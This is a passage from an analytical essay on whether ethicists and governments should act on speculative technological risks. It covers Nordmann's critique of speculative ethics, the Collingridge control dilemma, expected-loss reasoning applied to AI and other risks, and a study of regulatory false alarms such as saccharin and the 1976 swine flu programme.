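Both curves pass through the two measurements, but their values for 2020 differ by a factor of more than 8,000. Neither curve reaches the speed of natural speech in 2020, the date the workshop gave. That would have required the speed to grow by about 46 per cent a year, less than half the rate between 2002 and 2006. Nordmann suspected that the confidence in the minutes came from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. The chip industry used that law as a plan, which helped to make it come true, but nobody had a comparable plan for brain implants.

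Natural speech did not arrive in 2020. In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported in *Nature* that a paralysed man could produce 90 characters a minute by imagining he was writing by hand. Results from two papers in the same journal in August 2023 came much closer to the forecast. Willett's group helped a woman with motor neurone disease communicate at 62 words a minute, or about 3,000 bits on Nordmann's scale. Edward Chang's group at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute with a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke. Both systems got roughly a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported 97.5 per cent accuracy for a man who conversed at about 32 words a minute.

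The workshop was wrong about the date, since in 2023 the implants still worked at less than half the speed of conversation. It was right that paralysed people would regain something like speech within a couple of decades, but they did so by a different method, which would have been hard to predict from progress in spelling by concentration. Surgeons place electrodes on or in parts of the brain that control speech, the patient tries to talk, and software turns the signals into sounds and then into likely words.

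Nordmann also objected that no existing trend led from operating a device by concentration to communicating thoughts, because thoughts have meaning and science had not found meanings in the brain. The 2023 systems do not answer this objection, because they detect attempts to move the mouth. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford came closer to challenging it when they decoded sentences that participants only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. They also sometimes picked up numbers that people were counting silently, so they tested a lock that ignores inner speech until the user thinks of a password. Imagined speech is still far from thought in general, but mental privacy, one of Nordmann's examples of an if-and-then worry, had become a practical matter for a few patients. The researchers designed the lock once the device existed, which is when Nordmann would have expected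 useful work on the problem to begin.

### Who has to produce the evidence

Nordmann also accuses the promoters of enhancement of reversing the burden of proof. Someone who wants action on a threat normally has to show that it is real. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, in a 2006 paper on enhancing intelligence, put the burden on the sceptics. They suggested that many people object to raising human intelligence only because they prefer things as they are. Their test is to ask whether the objector would also oppose lowering it. They argue that anyone who opposes both seems to believe that the present level is the best possible, and should explain why. Nordmann compares this to creationists' demand that biologists either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as an equal.

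The comparison is unfair to Bostrom and Ord in one respect, because their test concerns whether higher intelligence would be good, and a person can answer that without believing it is coming soon. Nordmann's complaint is stronger against people who use the test as a reason to start preparing.

The complaint is more directly relevant to what Bostrom wrote about AI in the same year. Bostrom argued that assuming human-level AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He thought anyone who pictured 2050 without such machines was making a big assumption that might well be false, so it was important to consider that they might exist within 50 years. Nordmann read this as a claim that whatever nobody can rule out deserves to be taken seriously, and called the prospect "incredible". But Bostrom said only that nobody was entitled to be confident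 of either outcome, not that the two were equally likely.

Twenty of the forecast's 50 years have passed. AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem since 1859. These abilities are uneven, and in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. By most ordinary standards, though, the forecast is well on its way to coming true early.

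This does not show that Nordmann reasoned badly in 2007, because an argument about evidence has to be judged by the evidence available at the time. "Incredible" may have been a fair description if it meant poorly supported, but the last few years count heavily against it if it meant that sensible people could leave the possibility out of their plans.

The outcome is also some evidence about Nordmann's rule, but one case is not enough to judge it. That would require checking all the forecasts that ethicists following the rule would have ignored. In the same article, Nordmann dismisses molecular manufacturing, the building of products atom by atom, which enthusiasts expected within 20 to 50 years, and the indefinite extension of human life. Neither has arrived. A rule that was too strict about AI and speech implants but has so far been right about indefinite life extension might still be reasonable,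 depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Roache's approach makes that cost explicit. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation puts numbers on Price and Connelly's rule of thumb about improbable disasters. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a million lives has the same expected loss as the certain deaths of a thousand people. Roache noted that some versions of the precautionary principle cover only credible threats, and so leave out risks that this calculation includes. The calculation's weakness is that it needs a probability. Nordmann objects that for many futuristic technologies nobody has one, and that a writer who makes up a small number and multiplies it by a catastrophe can justify almost any research programme.

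### Why climate change is exempt

Warnings about global warming also begin with "if". Nordmann discusses the warning that if current trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. Nordmann thinks people responded to it properly. They asked whether there was reason to believe the trend would continue, and then what might stop it. Both questions concern present conditions. The forecast assumes no new human powers and no breakthrough in basic science. In a physical model, the warming follows from what people have already done to the atmosphere.

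Nordmann added that nobody was calling for ethical reflection on life in a world under water, which is no longer quite true. In 2023 Australia and Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific country, signed a treaty that lets some Tuvaluans settle in Australia each year and recognises that Tuvalu will remain a state even if the sea covers its land. The two governments moved from the "if" to the "then" without giving up on the "if". Few people would call the treaty speculative in the bad sense, because sea-level measurements had given the governments good reason to prepare.

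The exemption therefore tests where the uncertainty lies. Ozone loss in 1974 passes, and thought-reading implants in 2007 fail. AI takeover is harder to place because people disagree about whether the abilities it requires would continue the present trend or take a breakthrough. Nordmann's test clarifies this disagreement but cannot settle it.

### Ethical concern as a scarce resource

Even well-reasoned speculation might be a poor use of time. Nordmann describes ethical concern as scarce, and thinks that visions of mind-reading drew it away from deep-brain stimulation, which patients were already receiving. The editors of a book on nanoethics argued that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip later replied that this leaves out the other work the same people could have done.

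Roache accepted that effort is limited but denied that this favours present issues. An ethicist can waste a year on a trivial question about an existing product as easily as spend it on an important question about an imaginary one. If effort should go where it does the most good, whether a problem exists now is just one consideration, along with how many people it affects, how badly, and whether ethicists can do anything about it. This is a good answer to a ban on speculation, but a weaker one to Nordmann and Rip's claim that the balance in their own field was wrong. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* makes a similar complaint about neuroethics, that speculative scenarios have taken up much of the field's attention.

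Lazar rejects the idea that attention is a fixed quantity and says that how one campaign affects another is an empirical question, which researchers have since begun to test. Lazar also gives an example where looking ahead seems to have helped with a harm that is now present. Researchers showed early on that software trained on past decisions would discriminate if companies used it carelessly, and they proposed ways to correct it. Lazar credits this work with making the actual harm smaller than readers of the early literature might have feared. That is plausible, but the early literature may instead have exaggerated the harm, and Lazar gives no figures that would distinguish between the two explanations.

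Johnson and Romanis argue that a single piece of work can serve both purposes. Writers on artificial placentas have asked how hospitals would use them today. One writer imagines white women choosing which risks to take to have a child, while Black women face pressure to have the fetus removed and grown outside the body. The device does not exist in that form, but unequal treatment in maternity care does, and the scenario makes it more visible. Michelfelder (2011) had defended speculation about computing on related grounds in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, arguing that it raises values and questions that would otherwise go unmentioned. How far this answers Nordmann depends on the paper, because some imagined futures draw attention to a problem that patients have now, while others would interest only people who expect those futures to happen.

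The two sides also disagree about whether funding encourages or discourages speculation. In 2009, Nordmann and Rip saw a market for the ethics of nanotechnology and thought that scholars had met the demand with too much speculation. In 2023, Johnson and Romanis described universities and funders that reward practical effects on policy and the economy. According to one estimate they cite, work with such effects can earn a university six or seven times as much as research publications. Speculation may have gone from overfunded to underfunded in that time.

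### Can anyone judge a radically different human being?

Nordmann's last argument would apply even if attention were unlimited and the technology were certain to come. Nordmann argues that people cannot intelligibly imagine being something other than what they are, so they have no standpoint from which to say that a radically altered humanity would be better. For example, Nordmann asks whether the world would improve if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, or whether they might start beating each other up.

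Nordmann argues that enhancement enthusiasts avoid the difficulty by treating a person as a machine with separate settings. They pick a trait, such as strength or intelligence, and imagine a person with more of it. But in his view, a person's abilities are valuable only in a life and a society where they can be used. Nordmann also rejects the bioethicist Arthur Caplan's claim that farming and plumbing were already attempts to transcend human nature. He argues that ploughs and pipes made the world easier for people with limited bodies without removing those limits.

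Roache sets this argument aside, saying that the problem arguably does not exist. Nordmann still concedes that philosophers may invent any scenario they like, such as Descartes' demon that deceives people about everything they perceive, provided that they use it to learn about themselves and do not believe it. Nordmann also thinks it is a very good question to ask people whether they would choose the body and mind they have.

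Some questions about altered beings can also be considered without imagining what it is like to be one. Lazar observes that moral and political theories assume that all persons have roughly similar abilities and depend on one another. If some future AI systems counted as persons, they could copy themselves or merge, and those theories would need revision. The philosopher David Gunkel takes a similar view of robot rights. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* reports his reply to people who find the idea unthinkable, which is that critical thinking should examine why it seems so. Nordmann's argument is strongest against someone who claims to know that enhanced people would be better on the whole, and much weaker against someone who asks who could afford the enhancement or who could read the data from an implant.

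### Exploring the future without predicting it

Nordmann would have ethicists ask why anyone should accept a particular promise about the future now, rather than what the future will bring. They would take a vision that is attracting research money and ask how credible it is and whether it solves a problem that people acknowledge. Nordmann and Rip suggested scrutinising the quality of promises, since scientists, journalists and university press offices had little reason to check them and nobody held them to account. They also suggested that people stop discussing nanotechnology as a single thing, because antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise different ethical issues.

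Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, agreed with much of this but thought speculation should keep a place. In his view, anyone who speculates should first make clear how much of the imagined future rests on knowledge and how much on assumption. He calls this work explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics, because applied ethics tells people what to do and a speculative scenario cannot support such advice. Explorative philosophy studies what visions of the future mean, what they imply about human beings and what anyone can know about them. Mehnert and Grunwald (2024), in *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, describe the object of study as present images of the future, since nobody has access to the future itself.

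This change narrows the dispute considerably. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, distinguishes predicting the future from planning for a chosen future, exploring several possible futures, and critically examining the futures people already imagine. Urueña thinks that Nordmann's objections hold against anticipation understood as knowledge of what may come, and that they are also a reason to do more of the critical kind. Nordmann seems to have moved in the same direction, and has since argued with Grunwald in favour of studying people's existing visions and expectations of the future.

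Examining why people fear an engineered microbe can reveal a good deal about their values, but not whether the microbe would spread, and this limit matters for the most serious hypothetical harms. Finding out whether it would spread requires studying the organism and estimating the consequences, which is the kind of early work on outcomes that de Jong's exception allows. Waiting for good evidence before doing this work may also mean waiting until the technology is hard to change, a difficulty known as the control dilemma.

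## Why act before there is evidence of damage

### The control dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described the control dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge thought people rarely learn about a technology's bad effects while they can still change the technology to avoid them. Early on, they cannot know enough about the technology's harms "to warrant controlling its development". By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

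Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted how cars would affect the air or social life. Today the effects are obvious, but cars are hard to change because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. So much else depends on cars that changing them means changing roads, suburbs and fuel supplies too.

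The internet's security flaws became entrenched in a similar way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes early security conventions meant for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Governments dealt with such incidents one at a time, and by 2002 so many companies, agencies and users had a stake in the network that its flaws were effectively permanent. But researchers had pointed out the weaknesses long before Morris's program spread, so missed warnings were as much to blame as early ignorance.

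In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identify three assumptions behind the dilemma. Roughly, these are that a technology has distinct early and late stages, that its consequences are unknown in the early stage, and that outsiders such as governments lose the power to change it by the late stage. Liebert and Schmidt doubt all three. They note that Collingridge is vague about what counts as early or late, and that researchers can influence a technology from inside the laboratory. Much modern research also has a practical purpose from the start, which people can debate before there is a product.

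Croy mainly objects to the assumption about knowledge, because foresight comes in degrees. People in 1990 could not foresee everything about electric cars, but they could foresee far more than people in 1908 could about cars. Some problems, like the radioactive waste in Brey's example, arise from the technology itself rather than from any particular product. Doctors in 1925 knew enough to warn about leaded petrol, and chemists in 1974 knew enough to warn about CFCs.

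Collingridge's dilemma gives a reason to wait as well as a reason to act early. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply. A power system of many small plants, for example, is easier to correct than one that depends on a few huge ones. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and studied the American space shuttle as an example.

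Croy replied that flexibility costs money. A developer who can predict nothing about future mistakes cannot decide how much flexibility to buy, because the mistakes might be rare or trivial. Collingridge's remedy therefore also requires some estimate of the risk.

### When a precaution pays

The case for early attention needs four premises:

1. A technology has some real chance of causing serious harm.
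2. Something that people can do now would reduce that chance.
3. Doing it would cost less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.
4. Waiting for better evidence would cost more than acting now.

If all four are true, people should act before anyone has documented damage. The control dilemma supports only the premise about waiting.

The premise about cost can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the size of the loss, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* its cost. The precaution pays when

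*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Suppose that a safety programme costs $1 billion, the possible loss is $1 trillion, and the programme would remove a tenth of the risk. The programme pays for itself if the probability of the loss is above 1 per cent. If it removed the whole risk, the threshold would fall to 0.1 per cent. If it removed only a thousandth, it would break even only if the disaster were certain. People argue much more about the probability of disaster than about whether the proposed remedy would work, though both matter equally.

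The formula treats a small chance of a large loss as equivalent to a small certain loss if the expected loss is the same, but many people prefer the certain loss. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives the example of a choice between losing $20 for certain and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble has a slightly smaller expected loss, $19.80, but most people would rather lose the $20. People buy insurance for the same reason. A government that shared its citizens' dislike of large losses would spend somewhat more on precautions than the formula allows.

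In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most versions of Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

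Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. The comparison is useful for scale, but in 2020 officials could count deaths and knew roughly which measures would slow the virus. Nobody has comparable evidence about how a given sum would change the risk from AI.

### The price of waiting

A precaution that passes this test can still be premature, because next year's evidence might show that it is unnecessary. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a danger is real and that, if it is, it will cause a loss of 100. Removing the danger now costs 2. Removing it later, once people know whether it is real, costs 10, but they pay only if it is. There is also a chance, *q*, that by then it will be too late to prevent any of the loss.

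The average cost of waiting is

0.05 × [10 × (1 − *q*) + 100 × *q*] = 0.5 + 4.5*q*

Acting now costs 2, which is cheaper than waiting only if *q*, the chance that the problem can't be fixed later, is above one third. If people could almost always fix the problem later, waiting would be cheaper, even though the later remedy costs five times as much. The comparison also depends on how likely the danger is.

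| Chance that the danger is real | Average cost of waiting | When acting now is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.1 + 0.9*q* | Never |
| 5 per cent | 0.5 + 4.5*q* | When *q* is above one third |
| 20 per cent | 2 + 18*q* | Whenever there is any chance of being too late |

If the chance of harm is 5 per cent, a government that always acted early would restrict something harmless 19 times out of 20. Acting early could still lead to smaller losses on average than waiting, so a long record of false alarms would not prove that the government had been foolish.

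The example assumes that the early measure works. If it has only an even chance of working, and people can still try the later remedy when it fails, acting now is cheaper only if *q* is above 78 per cent. The risk that an early measure fails is one side of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm, but if they act too soon they may entrench measures that don't work, because rules can become as hard to remove as technologies.

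The example also assumes that people learn the truth while they wait. Some harms appear only when people use a product, so delaying its release also delays the evidence. That is a reason to release such a product sooner, provided its makers could withdraw it if it proved harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* models the adoption of technologies such as generative AI and finds that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. In this model, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity. Companies left to themselves would adopt it at the wrong pace because they do not bear all the damage.

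### Big bang, low bar

Price and Connelly's rule of thumb is that a bigger disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. Huw Price thinks that educated people often forget this kind of reasoning because it has no catchy name. Price (2024) proposes his title, *Big bang, low bar*, as a reminder like "correlation is not causation", a well-known phrase that helps scientists catch a common mistake.

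Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the elastic seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had warned managers in a memo six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The evening before the launch, with freezing temperatures expected, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued for hours for postponing it. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected.

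NASA's management said afterwards that it had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price argues that AI should meet a much higher standard of safety, and uses commercial aviation as a benchmark. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. Even that limit is generous under the expected-loss rule, because a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths.

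Price uses the principle against the *Nature* editorial on AI doomsday. Price does not claim that catastrophe is likely and grants that there are major figures on both sides, but thinks that those who dismiss the risk carry a heavier burden of proof. If those who warn of catastrophe are wrong, people will have spent some effort on a danger that did not exist, whereas if those who dismiss it are wrong, everyone may die. Anyone who wants to set the risk aside therefore has to be extremely confident that it is negligible. Price says the editors could not have had the expertise to be so certain, and calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

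This is a good reply to anyone who says the risk is too unlikely to discuss, but a weaker one to someone who accepts the risk but thinks present harms get too little attention. Price answers the second objection by repeating that people can worry about both, and adds that experts on each should work together.

The aviation figure of 1 in 10 million is also better used to decide which risks deserve attention than to decide which technologies to permit. Airlines can demonstrate their safety record because they have flown hundreds of millions of flights. No developer could show in advance that the risk from an unprecedented machine was that low, and neither could the makers of many other new technologies.

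### Where the probabilities come from

Nordmann's complaint that people make up the probabilities applies to everything above. Collingridge went further and denied that anyone could calculate the expected results of a new technology. In his view, people choosing a technology's direction are acting in ignorance rather than gambling with known odds.

Price replies that AI differs from more familiar risks only in degree. Risk managers often have to rely on imprecise, disputed probabilities from experts' judgments, and they have no better option when doing nothing is also a choice. There were no large statistical trials of the shuttle's seals in cold weather, yet the engineers' rough figure of 1 in 100 held up well. The fleet flew 135 missions and lost two vehicles, or about 1 in 68.

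People can sometimes use theory to predict harm without a track record. As Bommasani and colleagues observe, nobody needed to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. But physicists had a well-tested theory of the atom by then, while Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature. There is also no track record for an AI that could take over the world, whereas engineers had flown the space shuttle 24 times before the *Challenger* disaster.

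The formula helps somewhat here because people only need to know whether the probability is above a threshold. If the threshold is 1 per cent and every serious estimate lies between 2 and 20 per cent, people can act without settling which estimate is right. If the estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the formula cannot give an answer, but it still shows what the disagreement is about, which a general argument over optimism and pessimism would not.

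### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Another objection is known as Pascal's mugging, after a dialogue that Nick Bostrom published in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a huge reward the next day. Pascal does not believe him, but however small a chance he gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. By the same reasoning, anyone could justify stopping any project by describing a big enough disaster.

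Price calls this a reasonable point and suggests relying on expertise, since a warning from the engineers who designed a rocket counts for more than one from a passer-by. Price also argues that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Price's evidence for this is a 2021 survey of people who already worked on long-term risks from AI, and they would be expected to give high estimates. A much broader survey supports the point better. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. These are opinions about an event with no precedent and may all be wrong, but the estimates are far higher than the odds that Pascal gives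 the mugger.

The mugging also depends on stakes that can grow without limit. Some writers on existential risk count all the people who might ever live, and then almost any probability is large enough to justify acting. If only people now alive count, the most anyone can threaten is about 8 billion deaths. A one in a billion chance of that amounts to eight expected deaths. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, preventing them would justify spending $80 million. That is a lot of money for such a remote possibility, but it would not use up a government's budget. Jones's recommendation does not depend on future generations, so it avoids the mugging.

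Even with unlimited stakes, the reasoning would not always favour caution, because it is just as easy to imagine that a project stopped as a precaution would have saved humanity from an asteroid or a plague. Both sides then have tiny probabilities of enormous gains and losses. Nobody can say which side outweighs the other, so decisions have to rest on possibilities supported by at least some evidence.

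### Risks on both sides

Many laws and treaties require some form of precaution. The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls only for "cost-effective measures" against them. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is stronger. It covers any threat to health or the environment and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Other versions would ban an activity until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk.

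Sunstein, an American law professor, accepts weak versions of the principle, such as the Rio wording, and calls them a truism. He objects to strong versions, which demand strict regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. He argues that they offer no guidance at all, because regulation also creates risks, so they forbid the regulation they demand. Requiring long trials for new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients may die while they wait for good ones. Banning nuclear power removes the risk of a reactor accident, but the country may burn more coal.

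Sunstein also discusses a proposal to reduce the legal limit for arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, which would have cost more than $200 million a year. The lower limit might have saved as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. The cost per life saved was therefore roughly $2 million to $40 million, so the limit could have been a very good use of money or a poor one. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also warned that the cost of treatment had already driven some water companies out of business. Their customers had dug private wells, where the water contained even more arsenic.

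Sunstein attributes the appeal of the precautionary principle to how people think about risk. They mind losing something more than never getting it, so a side effect of a new drug upsets them more than a delay in getting a cure. They also tend to assume that nature is safe and that danger comes from human interference. As a result, they notice the risks of a new technology and overlook the risks of going without it.

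In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends the strong version as a rule about the burden of proof, under which companies must research the dangers of their own products. Under this reading, the principle can guide decisions, because it places a duty on one party and does not require every possible course of action to be safe. But the duty has drawbacks, some of which fall on patients, who wait longer for a drug they need when its maker spends extra years on trials.

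The expected-loss rule holds despite Sunstein's objection if people count all the downsides of a precaution, including the benefits it delays and any new dangers it creates, as well as the money spent on it. For a technology that might cure common diseases, the delay could be by far the largest downside. Price's principle needs the same correction, because slowing a beneficial technology can also be a disaster.

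### Studying a risk and restricting a technology

Research and a moratorium differ in cost and in how much they reduce the risk, so each has to be justified separately. A probability of harm that easily justifies a $10 million research programme may be far too low to justify banning an industry.

Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only further research. Somewhat stronger evidence might justify requiring companies to tell the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify legal controls. Sunstein does not specify how strong the evidence should be at each step, and he leaves out the severity of the harm, which Price would want to include.

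Research can also change whether it is better to act now or wait. Take the earlier example with a 5 per cent risk, and suppose there is an even chance that waiting will leave it too late. Waiting then costs 2.75 on average, while acting now costs 2. Suppose also that a study costing 0.5 would help people spot the danger sooner and prepare a remedy, reducing the chance of being too late to 10 per cent. Waiting while doing the study would cost 1.45 on average, less than either alternative. If the risk were only 1 per cent, however, the study would not be worth doing, because it would raise the average cost of waiting from 0.55 to 0.69.

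Other measures fall between research and prohibition. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bommasani and colleagues note that Anthropic added protections to one of these models, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 because the company could not be sure that leaving them out was safe. The companies added these safeguards without waiting for an attack, and people could still use the models.

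Collingridge's advice about correctable decisions also applies to precautions. A legislature unsure about a risk can pass a rule that expires after three years unless legislators vote to renew it. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, the mistake lasts only three years. This works only if the rule actually lapses and the interrupted research can restart, which may be difficult once a team has broken up and its funding has gone elsewhere.

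## How often early alarms were false

How readily a government should act on early warnings depends partly on how often they turn out to be wrong. Critics of the precautionary principle say this happens often, and several have published long lists of scares they consider baseless. For its first volume, published in 2001, *Late lessons from early warnings* asked industry representatives for examples of government precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none it considered suitable. A group of researchers then looked for such cases themselves.

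### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner revisited the cases in 2013 and explained that the team had searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from four works.

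For each case, they first consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then reviews by national agencies, and then individual papers. They counted a case as a false alarm only if officials had acted on the risk and there was later "high confidence" that the risk was absent. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as official action, but a decision to study the risk further did not. They judged the 88 cases as follows.

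| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulation followed | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
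| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four genuine cases were saccharin, Southern corn leaf blight, swine flu and food irradiation. In 1977 the United States decided to require a warning label on products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder tumours in rats. *Lack of Genotoxic and Carcinogenic Potential for Nonsugar Sweeteners*, a review of the animal evidence, attributes the tumours to a process that the WHO's cancer agency judged in 1999 to be irrelevant to humans. The label requirement ended in 2000, according to *Intestinal dysbiosis associated with non-nutritive sweeteners intake*. Southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease, ruined much of the American maize crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture had more maize planted in 1971 in case the disease returned, which it did, but it caused far less damage.

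### Swine flu and food irradiation

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. David Sencer, then director of the US Center for Disease Control, and his colleague Millar recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that blood tests showed the virus had spread to more than 200 recruits. Officials also had to act quickly because manufacturers, who grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the year's production. If they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not make more vaccine for several months.

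One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Sencer and others thought distributing it would then take too long. President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would offer vaccination to the whole population, and about 45 million people received it in ten weeks that autumn. Doctors then reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, among vaccinated people. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases, including six deaths, and the disorder was at least five times as common among the vaccinated as among everyone else. Officials halted the programme on 16 December. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter.

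The programme cost federal, state and local governments about $125 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, which Hansen and Tickner estimate cost roughly another $100 million. The 1968 influenza pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of a similar loss, a 6 per cent chance of a pandemic would have justified the combined expense on financial grounds alone. If it could have prevented half, the chance would have had to be about 12 per cent. The fact that the virus did not return does not prove that the chance was lower than that. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was an over-reaction, given what scientists knew at the time. Storing the vaccine would have spared people the nerve disorder, but vaccination would have started more slowly if the virus had come back.

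Food irradiation uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill bacteria and insects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew the approval in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It gave no new approvals until the 1980s. A WHO review concluded in 1981 that food irradiated below a certain dose was safe. The FDA then reviewed more than 400 animal studies and found only five good enough to support safety on their own. It allowed irradiated spices in 1983, and fruit, meat and eggs later.

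Nobody has a complete estimate of the losses caused by the delay. The US Department of Agriculture calculated that the benefits of irradiation would be two to three times its costs, and that treating a tenth of the country's poultry could save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner think consumers lost little, because cleaner slaughterhouses and kitchens can achieve the same result. Their argument is less convincing because slaughterhouses did not become clean enough. Many shoppers still refused irradiated food after the FDA allowed it, so lifting the restriction did not bring the full benefit.

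Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms may do only short-term damage because authorities can quickly notice over-regulation. Their four cases are poor evidence for this. A government restricted a product in only two of them, and the saccharin label lasted more than 20 years and the pause in approving irradiation about 15. The other two were responses to natural diseases, and in the swine flu case the precaution caused the injuries.

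### Real risks and unproven ones

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox called testing the precautionary principle in this way an excellent idea, but he rejected the result. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that a risk could count as real under the study's criteria when nobody had shown any harm. Regulators often assume the worst about exposure to be safe, and Cox said the study treated such assumptions as true values. For example, he said it took an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. He said it also treated statistical associations between a substance and a disease as proof that the substance caused the disease. He argued that researchers using such criteria could miss false alarms even if there were many.

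Some of the verdicts look too severe. The list includes the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate among the real risks, though food regulators generally consider it safe in ordinary amounts. Other verdicts are too lenient. The list puts the danger to people from BSE, or mad cow disease, among the undecided cases, although by 2013 more than 170 people in Britain had died of the human form. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and are confident only that the number of genuine false alarms is small.

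The rate of false alarms depends on how the undecided cases turn out. The usual summary, four out of 88, gives a rate of about 5 per cent, but the 88 include alarms that could not have counted as false because no regulation followed. Of the 32 cases classed either as real risks or as genuine false alarms, four were false, or one in eight. If all 32 undecided cases had led to regulation and later proved harmless, the figure would be 36 out of 64, which is more than half. The evidence on at least one of them, mobile phones, has moved towards harmlessness. A review commissioned by the WHO found in 2024 that phones probably do not cause brain cancer, even after ten years of use.

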